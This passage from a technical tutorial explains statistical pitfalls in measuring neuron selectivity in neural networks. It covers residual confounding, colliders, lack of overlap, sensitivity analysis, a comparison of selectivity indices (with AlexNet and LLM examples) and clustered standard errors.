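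When only one measure is available, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. In the example, an assumed reliability of 0.7 gives a disease coefficient of 0.14, while 0.5 gives zero and 0.4 gives −0.125. Anyone claiming a positive effect would therefore have to argue that the reliability is well above 0.5. In Westfall and Yarkoni's data, one trait predicted drug use beyond five others only if the measures had a reliability of at least 0.78, but the estimated average reliability was 0.74.

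Honest correction also takes more data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations a structural equation model needs to detect a real effect 80% of the time when the covariate is a strong confounder:

| Partial correlation of predictor and outcome | Exact covariate | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

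The disease effect of 0.2 in the invented example is a partial correlation of only about 0.14.

### Thresholds and coarse categories

Even a covariate measured without error leaves residual confounding if the regression models its effect with the wrong shape, as happened with the unit whose activation jumps midway between the class means. In a noiseless version of that unit, activation is 1 when rarity Z is above 1 and 0 otherwise, with Z measured from the average everyday noun so that the class means are 0 and 2. The unit is active on 84% of diseases and 16% of everyday nouns, a raw difference of 0.68. The best straight line within each class has a slope of 0.24, so a linear adjustment removes 2 × 0.24 = 0.48. The remaining 0.20 becomes the disease coefficient, with t ≈ 5.

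A curve flexible enough to follow the jump would remove the whole difference, but only if the researcher knows each word's rarity exactly. The table adds the same measurement error as before:

| Disease coefficient (true value 0) | Exact rarity | Rarity with error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Flexible curve | 0 | 0.41 |

When the counts are noisy, a spline barely helps, because measurement error blurs the jump. Agreement between the linear and spline adjustments therefore does not show that either worked.

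Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, recommend checking whether the residuals are still related to curved functions of the covariate. For the threshold unit, a plot of the residuals against rarity would show a jump at Z = 1.

Yu and colleagues also warn against cutting a continuous covariate into a few categories, because this introduces measurement error even when the original values are exact. If the researcher adjusts the original linear unit only for whether a word is "rare" or "common", with the cut midway between the class means, the disease coefficient is 0.19 (t = 2.6). This adjustment removes only about 60% of the confounding.

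### Controls that change the question

Adding covariates can also make the estimate worse. For example, a word's surprisal under the model is a mediator if disease names have high surprisal and the unit responds to surprisal. The adjusted coefficient then measures only the part of the unit's response to diseases that is not due to surprisal. A coefficient of zero would mean that the unit responds to diseases only because their names have high surprisal, not that it fails to respond to them.

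Even this reading requires that nothing else affects both surprise and the activation. Suppose that disease names raise surprise by 1, and that unusual surroundings raise it too:

surprise = D + U + error

where U is how unusual the surroundings are, and U and the error each have a variance of 1. The unit responds only to the surroundings, with activation = 0.5 × U + noise. If the surroundings are equally unusual in both classes, the raw difference in activation is zero. Within a class, the slope of activation on surprise is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The classes differ by 1 on surprise, so the adjusted disease coefficient is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

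Surprise is a collider here, a variable that two others both influence. When a disease name and an everyday noun are equally surprising, the disease name tends to have more ordinary surroundings, because the name itself accounts for some of the surprise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases that each put people in hospital. Among hospital patients the diseases are negatively correlated, because a patient without one is more likely to have the other. Controlling for a collider can reverse a conclusion. In an example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), it changes a correct coefficient of 0.20 to −0.19.

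Selecting inputs can have the same effect as adjusting for a collider. Suppose a researcher keeps only passages that a classifier has flagged as medical. A disease name can be enough to flag a passage, but passages without one need other medical vocabulary to be kept. A unit that responds to this other vocabulary would then appear to respond negatively to disease names. Yu and colleagues describe a case in which selection reduces the correlation between a predictor and its confounder to exactly zero. Adjusting for the confounder then changes nothing, although the estimate is still biased. The researcher therefore has to check which features the filter selected on, as well as whether the filtered sample is balanced.

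Another unit's activation is a poor control for a similar reason, and what the adjusted coefficient means depends on where that unit sits:

- An earlier unit that feeds the unit under test is a mediator. The coefficient then measures the response to the concept that arrives by other routes.
- A unit in the same layer may receive the same disease signal from earlier layers. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator itself. The coefficient measures what one unit adds to the other, so two near-copies of a disease detector could both appear unselective.
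- A later unit may be a consequence of the activation under test. If it copies that activation and adds noise with the same variance as the activation has within each class, the adjusted coefficient is half the true effect.

In the last case, a true effect of zero stays zero if nothing else confounds the comparison, so the regression can still test whether there is any effect, but it can't measure the effect's size. The same problem arises with the model's uncertainty about the next token, because the unit under test may influence it. The unit can't influence surprise at the current token, because in a left-to-right model that surprise depends on the prediction made one token earlier.

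Token identity is the most thorough control for surface form, but it can make the comparison impossible. If the concept is a set of words, such as the 200 disease names, and each word gets its own category, the concept label never varies within a category, so β can't be estimated however many sentences each word has. Some software drops one of the word categories and still reports a disease coefficient, but its value depends on which word is dropped. With a ridge penalty, the coefficient depends on how the penalty divides the effect between the label and the words.

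Adjusting for token identity is informative if some words appear both with and without the concept, as "thrush" does because it names both a disease and a bird. The coefficient is then the average effect of the disease meaning within such words. "Asthma" contributes nothing to it because it always names a disease. For words like "asthma", the researcher can adjust for properties that other words share, such as frequency, number of tokens and ending.

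A covariate can do harm even if it has no effect on the activation. For instance, controlling for a word's position in the researcher's list is harmless only if the regression already includes every confounder. Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for a variable that predicts the treatment (here, the concept label) but not the outcome (the activation) amplifies any bias from a missing confounder. Predicting the label well is therefore not a reason to include a covariate. If such a variable explains half the variance in the label and is unrelated to the missing confounder, the bias doubles.

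### When the classes do not overlap

Suppose everyday nouns have rarities between 3 and 5, and disease names between 6 and 8. The regression still gives a disease coefficient, but no everyday noun is as rare as any disease name, so the coefficient comes from extending a line fitted within each class across the gap.

A unit that responds only to diseases and a unit that responds to any word rarer than 5.5 would produce identical data here, because both are inactive on all the everyday nouns and active on all the diseases. A linear adjustment gives both units the same disease coefficient, and a spline can't distinguish them either because there are no data in the gap. The linear model's confidence interval accounts for noise and for the correlation between disease and rarity, but not for the possibility that the effect of rarity is nonlinear in the gap.

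With one covariate, histograms of the two classes plotted on the same axes show where overlap is missing. With several, the researcher can fit a logistic regression that predicts the concept label from the covariates. Inputs with a predicted probability near 0 or 1 have few comparable inputs in the other class.

Overlap becomes rarer as the number of covariates grows. If the classes differ by one SD on a single normally distributed covariate, their distributions overlap by 62%. With four independent covariates that each differ by one SD, the overlap falls to 32%, and with 16 it falls to 5%. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if every input must have a reasonable chance of belonging to either class, the average difference between the classes per covariate has to shrink as covariates are added.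 A long list of covariates is therefore more likely to include every confound, but it also makes it less plausible that comparable inputs exist.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) covers the extreme case where the researcher adjusts for the entire text. The text determines whether it has the attribute under study, so no text with the attribute has an identical counterpart without it. The paper's solution is to learn a representation of the text that keeps the information needed to account for confounding but discards enough of the rest to restore overlap. This only works if the two kinds of information can be separated, which is doubtful for a word whose meaning is the concept.

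Trimming, one of the methods in *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020), drops inputs from regions without overlap. In the original invented example, the classes overlap only slightly in rarity. Keeping only words with a predicted probability between 0.1 and 0.9 would discard about half of the 400 words. The standard error of the disease coefficient would rise only from 0.071 to about 0.081, because the discarded words contributed little to the comparison.

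Trimming also reduces the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. For the threshold unit, it would reduce the false disease coefficient left by linear adjustment from 0.20 to about 0.02, because the probability that a word names a disease rises almost linearly with rarity over the remaining range. The result then applies only to words of intermediate rarity.

If the classes do not overlap at all in rarity, trimming and matching leave nothing to compare. The only real solution is to collect inputs that create overlap, such as the names of obscure birds, or common illness names like "cold" and "flu". A researcher who cannot find any should not claim to have separated the effect of disease from the effect of rarity.

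### How strong would a missing confound have to be?

The researcher can never list every confound, but can calculate how strong an omitted one would have to be to explain the result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, start from the standard formula for omitted-variable bias:

bias = γ × δ

With the measured covariates held constant, γ is the difference in activation associated with a one-unit difference in the omitted variable, and δ is the difference in that variable between the classes.

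Suppose a unit has an estimated disease effect of 0.2 after adjustment for rarity, but the researcher suspects that the unit detects endings such as "-itis" and "-osis". If 30% of the diseases and none of the other nouns have such an ending, δ is 0.3. To account for the whole effect, the ending would have to raise the activation by 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67. That is more than the noise SD of 0.5. The researcher can test this by recording the unit's activation on the non-disease words "metamorphosis" and "osmosis".

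For confounds that nobody has thought of, Cinelli and Hazlett propose a robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variance that an omitted confound would have to explain in both the concept label and the activation to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

With t = 2.8 and 397 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 13%, so a confound that explained 13% of the remaining variance in both the label and the activation would reduce the estimated effect to zero. Explaining only about 4% of each would make the result non-significant at the 5% level. In the worst case, where the confound explains all the remaining variance in the activation, it would need to explain only 2% of the remaining variance in the label, which is the label's partial R², to reduce the estimate to zero.

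A confound can fully explain a result that has a high robustness value. In the invented example, the raw comparison (t = 8.9) has a robustness value of 36%, but rarity explains the entire difference because it accounts for 50% of the variance in the label and 20% of the variance in activation within the classes. A confound's association with either the label or activation can fall below the robustness value if its association with the other is strong enough. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) therefore follows Cinelli and Hazlett and sets no cutoff.

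Researchers often judge whether a confound of a given strength is plausible by comparing it with a covariate they have measured. They might argue, for example, that nothing they omitted is likely to be half as strong as rarity. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal comparisons like this can mislead, because omitting a confounder also distorts the apparent strength of the measured covariates, and they derive formal bounds instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) notes that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions when the measured and omitted variables are correlated, as word frequency and word endings may well be. The survey-weights paper adds that a result can look robust only because none of the measured covariates was important.

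If each disease name appears in many sentences, the concept label varies only between words. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) defines the confound's strength at the group level in such cases, here the word. Treating 50 sentences per word as 50 independent inputs would inflate the degrees of freedom and give a misleading robustness value.

These calculations cover only omitted confounds. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists handling other biases, ideally all at once, as an open problem. A robustness value of 13% therefore does not account for bias from noisy word counts, a collider among the controls or a lack of overlap between the classes.

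## What each selectivity index measures, and where it misleads

A regression coefficient is on the unit's own activation scale, so an effect of 0.2 can be large for one unit and negligible for another. To compare units, researchers use a selectivity index, a number that summarises how much more a unit responds to one class of inputs than to others. Eight such indices are common, and two of them can rank the same units in opposite orders.

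### Eight definitions

In the formulas below, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and SD of the activation a on inputs with the concept, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for all other inputs. Several indices treat the unit as a detector, which counts the concept as detected when a exceeds a threshold. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of concept inputs above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of other inputs above it. Precision is the share of inputs above the threshold that contain the concept, and prevalence is the share of all inputs that contain it.

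| Index | Formula | Value without selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast index | (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀) | 0 |
| d-prime (d′) | (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2) | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Probability that a random concept input has a higher activation than a random other input, counting ties as half | 0.5 |
| Maximum informedness | Largest value of hit rate − false positive rate at any threshold | 0 |
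| Precision among top activations | Share of the k most active inputs that contain the concept | Prevalence |
| Average precision | Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ, where Rⱼ and Pⱼ are recall and precision at the j-th threshold, from the highest down | About the prevalence |
| Mutual information | Σ p(a, c) × log₂ [p(a, c) / (p(a) × p(c))], summed over activation levels a and classes c | 0 |
| Lifetime sparseness | [1 − (mean of a)² / (mean of a²)] / (1 − 1/n), over n inputs | Does not use the concept label |

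Morcos and colleagues modelled their contrast index on indices from neuroscience, and cite De Valois (1982), Britten (1992), and Freedman and Assad (2006). Such an index might compare a neuron's firing rate for one direction of motion with its rate for the opposite direction. d′ and the ROC curve come from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer detects a faint signal. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and d′ equals Cohen's d when the two classes are the same size. Lifetime sparseness also comes from neuroscience, where it describes how few of many stimuli excite a neuron.

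The next table applies all eight to three invented units, using 200 disease names and 200 everyday nouns:

- The rarity unit is the one from the running example, which responds only to rare words. If the nouns have an average rarity of Z = 4 and the diseases Z = 6, its mean activations are 1.0 and 1.5.
- The sparse unit has an activation of 1 on 20 of the diseases and 0 on every other word.
- The offset unit averages 10.5 on diseases and 10.0 on nouns, with an SD of 0.1 in each class.

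| Index | Rarity unit | Sparse unit | Offset unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast index | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| d′ | 0.89 | 0.47 | 5.00 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.55 | above 0.99 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Precision among the top 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.73 | 0.55 | above 0.99 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Lifetime sparseness | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

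The contrast index ranks the sparse unit first and the offset unit last, while d′ does the reverse. Five of the eight indices rank the rarity unit, which does not respond to disease, above the sparse unit, which is active only on diseases.

### Faults of the contrast index

Suppose a unit averages 1.0 on diseases and 0.5 on other words, which gives a contrast index of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. Subtracting a baseline of 0.4 from every activation changes the means to 0.6 and 0.1 and more than doubles the index, to 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The index changes this much even though the baseline carries no information about the input and the next layer could cancel it with a constant.

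Negative activations are a bigger problem because they can push the index above 1, its intended maximum. Firing rates cannot be negative, and neither can the output of a ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) records activations after a ReLU and states that its version of the index assumes they are positive. Many language models instead use GELU, a smoother function whose output can dip slightly below zero. Class means of 0.1 and −0.05 then give an index of 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, and means of 0.1 and −0.09 give 19.

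*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used absolute values in the denominator for a vision transformer with GELU layers. Taking the absolute value of each mean keeps the index from exceeding 1, but it also makes the index equal 1 for any two means of opposite sign, even 0.001 and −0.001.

The index also ignores how much activations vary within a class. The offset unit scores only 0.02, although it separates the diseases from the nouns almost perfectly. A unit that is active on only one image scores 1, even though it is inactive on the rest of that image's class.

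### When d′ is a fair summary

d′ takes the variation into account, and a baseline does not affect it. If activations are normally distributed in each class with equal SDs, d′ determines the AUC, which is Φ(d′ / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the rarity unit this gives Φ(0.894 / 1.414) = 0.74.

Some units come close to this ideal. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-2's hidden-state units on five text datasets. Average kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, was between 3.0 and 3.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Average skewness was near zero, but this is weak evidence because units skewed in opposite directions would cancel out. More convincingly, between 94% and 100% of units, depending on the dataset, had a cumulative distribution within 0.1 of the normal curve.

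Neurons after a ReLU and sparse-autoencoder features don't fit this description, since most of their activations can be zero. The sparse unit's d′ of 0.47 counts as a small to medium effect, even though the unit never activates on a noun.

### Indices for many classes

The running example has one concept, chosen in advance. Image networks often have 1,000 classes, so Morcos and colleagues picked the class with the highest mean activation and compared it with the mean activation across the other classes. This biases the index upward, because the highest mean is partly due to which images happened to be sampled.

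Suppose a unit responds equally to all 1,000 classes, its SD equals its mean, and the researcher has 50 images per class. Each class average then has a standard error of 14% of the true mean (1/√50). The highest of 1,000 such averages typically lies about 3.2 standard errors above the true mean, or 46% too high, so the index is about 0.46 / 2.46 = 0.19 instead of zero. If the SD is three times the mean, as it might be for a sparse unit, the index exceeds 0.4. Choosing the class on half of the images and computing the index on the other half removes this bias. (Choosing the best of many units creates a similar bias of its own.)

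A unit can also carry information about several classes, in which case its contrast index is low. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, acknowledges this limitation. Mutual information captures such units, so the choice of index can reverse a conclusion. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, the units had lower contrast indices but higher mutual information with the classes than units in networks trained without it.

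Mutual information has an upward bias of its own in small samples. To estimate it, researchers usually sort activations into bins and count how often each class appears in each bin. Even if the unit is unrelated to the classes, chance makes the mixture of classes differ a little from bin to bin, and the formula counts every such difference as information. The estimate can never be negative, so these errors do not cancel out over repeated samples. With B bins, K classes and N inputs, the bias is roughly

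(B − 1) × (K − 1) / (2N × ln 2) bits

For 400 words, two classes and ten bins, this is 0.016 bits, about an eighth of the rarity unit's true value. For 1,000 classes with 50 images each, it is 0.13 bits. A comparison between two units is therefore fair only if it uses the same number of bins, classes and inputs for both.

### Butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) show how much the choice of index matters in practice in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded units in the last hidden layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they analysed had a contrast index above 0.9, which means that a unit's mean activation on one class was more than 19 times its mean on the rest.

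Only 14 of those fc7 units had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most. The two indices also often gave conflicting results for individual units. Unit fc7.31 had the highest contrast index of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11% of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its supposed class. Unit fc7.0 had a contrast index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%. A high contrast index therefore does not mean that a unit responds more to one class than to any other.

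Gale and colleagues also used a much stricter index, recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than every image outside the class does. The best unit in the network, fc7.255, scored only 0.08 for Monarch butterflies, although its contrast index was 0.90 and its precision 0.97. This index is too strict for most purposes, because a single odd photograph among the more than 700,000 images outside the class can sharply lower the score.

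They describe unit fc6.1199 in the most detail. Of its 60 most active images, 59 were Monarchs. Zhou and colleagues (2015) counted any unit with a precision above 0.75 as an object detector, so this one easily qualifies. Its contrast index was 0.92. But the 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data. The rest were spread over the whole range of activations, from 0 to 95 with a mean of 39, and 72 did not activate the unit at all.

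Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" in two senses. Their methods section defines it as the share of images outside the class that exceed the threshold, which is the false positive rate. In their results, it means the share of images above the threshold that are outside the class, which is one minus precision. They report false alarm rates above 99% in this second sense for fc6.1199 and unit 3290, at the thresholds where informedness peaks at 0.82 and 0.91 respectively, the latter being the highest of any unit. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false positive rate, so it could not be this high if the false positive rate were above 99%.

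Unit 3290 has an informedness of 0.91, so its false positive rate is at most 9%. But 9% of the 720,000 other images is about 65,000, far more than the 1,241 Monarch images. Other images could therefore make up to about 98% of those above the threshold, so "above 99%" looks slightly too high. On a test set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, at most about 8% of the images above the same threshold would not be Monarchs.

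Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. This is reasonable if a detector has to pick out a class that makes up one image in 580, but the units can still be quite selective. The AUC is never lower than the maximum informedness, so a randomly chosen Monarch image activates unit 3290 more than a randomly chosen image from another class at least 91% of the time.

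### Precision and the base rate

The same arithmetic applies to any rare concept. Suppose a unit detects disease names with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and one word in a thousand is a disease name. In a million words:

1. 1,000 are disease names, and 900 of them exceed the threshold.
2. 999,000 are other words, and 49,950 of them exceed it too.
3. Precision is 900 / (900 + 49,950) = 1.8%.

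Precision depends on how common the concept is, while informedness stays at 0.85:

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.7% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% |
| 0.001 | 1.8% |

A precision of 95% on 200 diseases and 200 nouns is therefore weak evidence of how the unit would perform on ordinary text. To reach even 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.001, the unit would need a false positive rate below 0.1%. If a paper reports the hit rate and the false positive rate, readers can calculate the precision for any prevalence.

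Indices that ignore prevalence have the opposite weakness, because they can be high even when a unit responds to something broader than the concept. Suppose a unit is active only on medical terms and on all of them, half of these terms are disease names, and disease names make up one word in a thousand. On ordinary text, the unit detects disease names with an AUC of 0.9995 and an informedness of 0.999, because other medical terms are a tiny fraction of the non-disease words. Average precision is only 0.5, because half of the words that activate the unit are not disease names. But average precision is also perfect if the only controls are everyday nouns, so the controls have to include medical words that do not name diseases.

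Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics penalize a concept label that is too narrow or too broad for a unit. To make a label too narrow, they randomly deleted half of the concept's labels. To make it too broad, they added random labels until the concept was twice as common. A metric passed a test if its score dropped noticeably for over 90% of units. When labels were missing, the AUC with the activation as the score dropped noticeably for only 53% of units, and the plain difference in means for 60%. Precision among the most active inputs never dropped when labels were added, since a unit that responds only to dogs has perfect precision for "animal".

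The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union (which ranks units exactly as F1 does), and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Oikarinen and colleagues compute AUPRC with the concept label as the score and the unit's activity as the truth, so what they call recall is precision in this section. Average precision as defined here reverses those roles. They call that version "Inverse AUPRC" and rate it borderline because it narrowly failed a theoretical test on balanced data but passed on real units.

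On units with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, correlation was the best at scoring correct descriptions above incorrect ones. But it depends on prevalence too. The rarity unit's activation has a correlation of 0.41 with the disease label in a balanced sample, but only 0.03 if one word in a thousand is a disease name, even with the same difference between classes.

### No index removes a confound

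A confound affects every index that uses the concept label. The rarity unit's AUC of 0.74 for diseases comes entirely from rarity, and switching to d′ or average precision cannot correct this. Correcting it requires adjusting the inputs or the activations.

One method is to compute the index within strata. The researcher sorts the words into narrow bands of rarity, computes the AUC in each band, and averages the results, weighting each band by its number of possible disease–noun pairs:

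stratified AUC = Σ (n₁ × n₀ × AUC) / Σ (n₁ × n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of diseases and nouns in a band. Bands that contain only one class contribute nothing. For the rarity unit, the stratified AUC approaches 0.5 as the bands become narrower. With two wide bands, split midway between the class means, it would be about 0.60, because the diseases are still rarer than the nouns within each band.

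The alternative is to compute the index on adjusted activations:

adjusted activation = A − γ × (Z − m)

Here m is a reference level of rarity, and γ is the rarity coefficient from a regression that also includes the disease label. This adjustment gives the rarity unit a d′ of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. For the version of the unit with a true disease effect of 0.2, the adjustment lowers the AUC from 0.81 to 0.61. If the regression left out the disease label, the AUC would fall too far, to 0.56.

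The contrast index cannot be interpreted after this adjustment, because its value depends on the arbitrary choice of m. For the unit with the true effect of 0.2, the index is 0.07 if m is 5 and 1 if m is 0. The adjustment also suits sparse units poorly, because subtracting a multiple of rarity makes most of their zeros nonzero. Stratifying avoids both problems but requires enough inputs of each class in every band. With several covariates, the researcher can form bands from the predicted probability that an input contains the concept.

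### Current practice

Average precision is still a common way to select units. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used it to search the language model Llama 3 for neurons that respond to the Big Five personality traits. Their inputs were the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 per trait. For each trait, they ranked the statements by each neuron's activation, computed the average precision of each ranking, and kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores.

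The baseline for these scores is about 0.25, the average precision of a random ranking of 60 statements, 12 of them positive. A rule that counts the top 1,000 neurons as selective would do so even if every score were close to that baseline. With so few statements, some neurons will also score well by luck.

Harada and Hamada also report that the top 10% of neurons for one trait overlap with those for another far less than chance would predict. The index partly guarantees this, because a neuron that ranks the statements about extraversion highest must rank those about agreeableness lower, which counts against it for agreeableness. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that the procedure favours neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others.

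Where Harada and Hamada recorded activations adds a possible confound. Their prompt asked the model to name the trait each statement describes, and they recorded at the last token, just before the answer. A neuron that helps the model produce the word "Extraversion" would look selective for the trait. Repeating the ranking with a prompt that does not ask for a label would test for this confound.

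Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used an index that needs no labelled inputs. They compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and computed the excess kurtosis of the similarities. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and high if a few tokens stand out. Like lifetime sparseness, it can identify a neuron as specialised but does not show what the neuron responds to.

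In one test, two neurons that both activate on JavaScript code were each used to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. One neuron, which had a counterpart with similar activations in a separately trained model, achieved an F1 score of 0.98. The other had no such counterpart and scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of random selection. It seems to respond to web programming more broadly. A neuron that activates strongly on a concept can therefore be a near-perfect detector of it or a nearly useless one, and testing on labelled examples that include close alternatives can distinguish the two. Even an F1 of 0.98 does not show that the neuron represents JavaScript itself, since a neuron that detected syntax found only in JavaScript would do just as well.

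| Question | Suitable index |
|---|---|
| How far apart are the classes, if activations are roughly normal? | d′, stating which SD it uses |
| How reliably does the concept raise the activation, whatever the distribution? | AUC, within strata |
| How well can a single threshold separate the classes? | Maximum informedness, with the hit rate and false positive rate |
| Can the unit find the concept in ordinary text? | Average precision or F1, at the prevalence of that text |
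| What do the strongest activations have in common? | Precision among top activations, with the hit rate at the same threshold |
| Does the unit carry information about any of many classes? | Mutual information, corrected for bias |
| Is the unit active on only a few inputs, whatever they contain? | Lifetime sparseness, if activations are never negative |
| How does the unit compare with those in earlier studies of ReLU networks? | Contrast index, with the class chosen on separate inputs |

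## Standard errors and null distributions when observations are not independent

A unit with no selectivity will still get a nonzero coefficient or index on any finite set of inputs. Standard errors and null distributions describe how large such chance results tend to be. They were easy to calculate in the invented example because each of the 400 words appeared in its own sentence. Few real datasets are like this. Researchers more often put a few dozen words into many sentences, fill a few templates with many words, or record every token of a few hundred documents. Activations from the same word, template or document resemble one another, so they form clusters, and an analysis that counts each activation as separate evidence will underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

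### Forty words in ten sentences each

Suppose the researcher takes 20 disease names and 20 equally rare nouns and puts each word in 10 sentences, which again gives 400 activations. The unit does not respond to disease or rarity, but it responds more to some words than others, perhaps because of their spelling. The activations have an SD of 0.5. Half of their variance is between words and half is between sentences that contain the same word, so two activations for the same word have a correlation of ρ = 0.5.

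The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the difference between the classes. With m observations per cluster, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

The 400 activations therefore give only as much precision as 400 / 5.5 ≈ 73 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5 ≈ 2.35, from 0.050 to 0.117.

In a t test that ignores the clustering, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.050 = 0.098. This threshold is only 0.84 true standard errors, so when there is no real difference, the test gives a false positive 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. It also exaggerates the evidence for real effects. A true disease effect of 0.2 would typically give t = 4.0, when the correct value is 1.7.

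Adding sentences per word raises the false positive rate. With 100 sentences per word, the design effect is 50.5 and the false positive rate is 78%. The effective sample rises only from 73 to 79, and it can never exceed 40 / 0.5 = 80. Adding words increases the effective sample much more. With 80 words in five sentences each, there are still 400 activations, but the effective sample is 133.

Even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. Suppose a researcher labels whole documents as medical or non-medical and records 500 tokens from each. If tokens from the same document have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 6.

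The formula assumes that the label is the same throughout a cluster. If every template contains the same diseases and the same control nouns, a template that raises all activations by the same amount does not change the difference between the two classes. But a template can also change the size of the disease effect, much as Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that circuits in GPT-2 small depended on the template. Ten templates provide only ten observations of how the effect varies with phrasing, however many words fill them.

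### Neurons that drift

Many studies have reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, encode an action value, which is the reward an animal expects from a particular action. Neuroscientists have argued over these findings, which may result from treating dependent observations as independent. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, whose reward probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. The researchers estimate both action values from the animal's past choices and rewards, and regress a neuron's spike count on them. If exactly one of the two coefficients is significant, they classify the neuron as encoding an action value.

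Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and paired them with unrelated simulated sessions. The usual analysis classified 42% of these neurons as encoding an action value, compared with about 10% expected by chance. It gave the same percentage for neurons designed to encode an action value, so the percentage alone could not distinguish real encoding from drift.

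The error arises because action values change gradually as the animal learns, and a drifting firing rate also stays similar from one trial to the next. Two slowly changing quantities often rise and fall together by coincidence, but the test counts each trial as independent evidence. Doubling the number of blocks did not lower the error rate, because a longer session also lowers the threshold for significance.

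Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then repeated the test on real recordings, again using action values from unrelated simulated sessions:

| Recording | Neurons classified as encoding an action value |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats in a learning task | 43% |

One of the two proposed remedies is a permutation test that compares a neuron's t value for the action values of its own session with its t values for those of other sessions. This test reduced false positives among drifting neurons to the chance level, but it detected only 29% of the true action-value neurons. In 214 basal ganglia neurons from an earlier experiment, it reduced the share that appeared to encode an action value from 32% to 3.6%, with about 2% expected by chance.

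The other remedy is to change the experiment so that the reward probabilities vary randomly from trial to trial, with a colour cue indicating which pair applies. The researcher then regresses the later spike counts on the reward probabilities. In simulations, this method detected 59% of true action-value neurons and misclassified 8.5% of drifting ones, about the chance rate. Using action values estimated from behaviour would reintroduce the problem, because those estimates still change slowly.

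They also identified a mistake unrelated to drift. Some simulated neurons encoded only the probability of choosing an action, which depends on both action values. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as encoding a single action value, because noise often left only one coefficient significant. A researcher would make the same mistake by calling a unit selective for diseases but not for symptoms because only the disease coefficient is significant. That claim requires testing the difference between the two coefficients.

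Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing their earlier recordings. They first tried each statistical test on simulated neurons that had no relation to value but fluctuated about as much from trial to trial as the real ones. The conventional t test classified more than 10% of these neurons as encoding an action value, about twice the nominal rate of 5%. Four stricter tests stayed near the nominal rate. Two of them replaced the session's behaviour with behaviour from other sessions or simulated ones. The other two generated artificial spike counts by randomising the phases of the neuron's fluctuations, which preserves how much of the variation is fast or slow but changes when the peaks occur.

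In the real rat data, three of the four tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every brain area except the dorsolateral striatum. The session permutation test found fewer, but still a significant number in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

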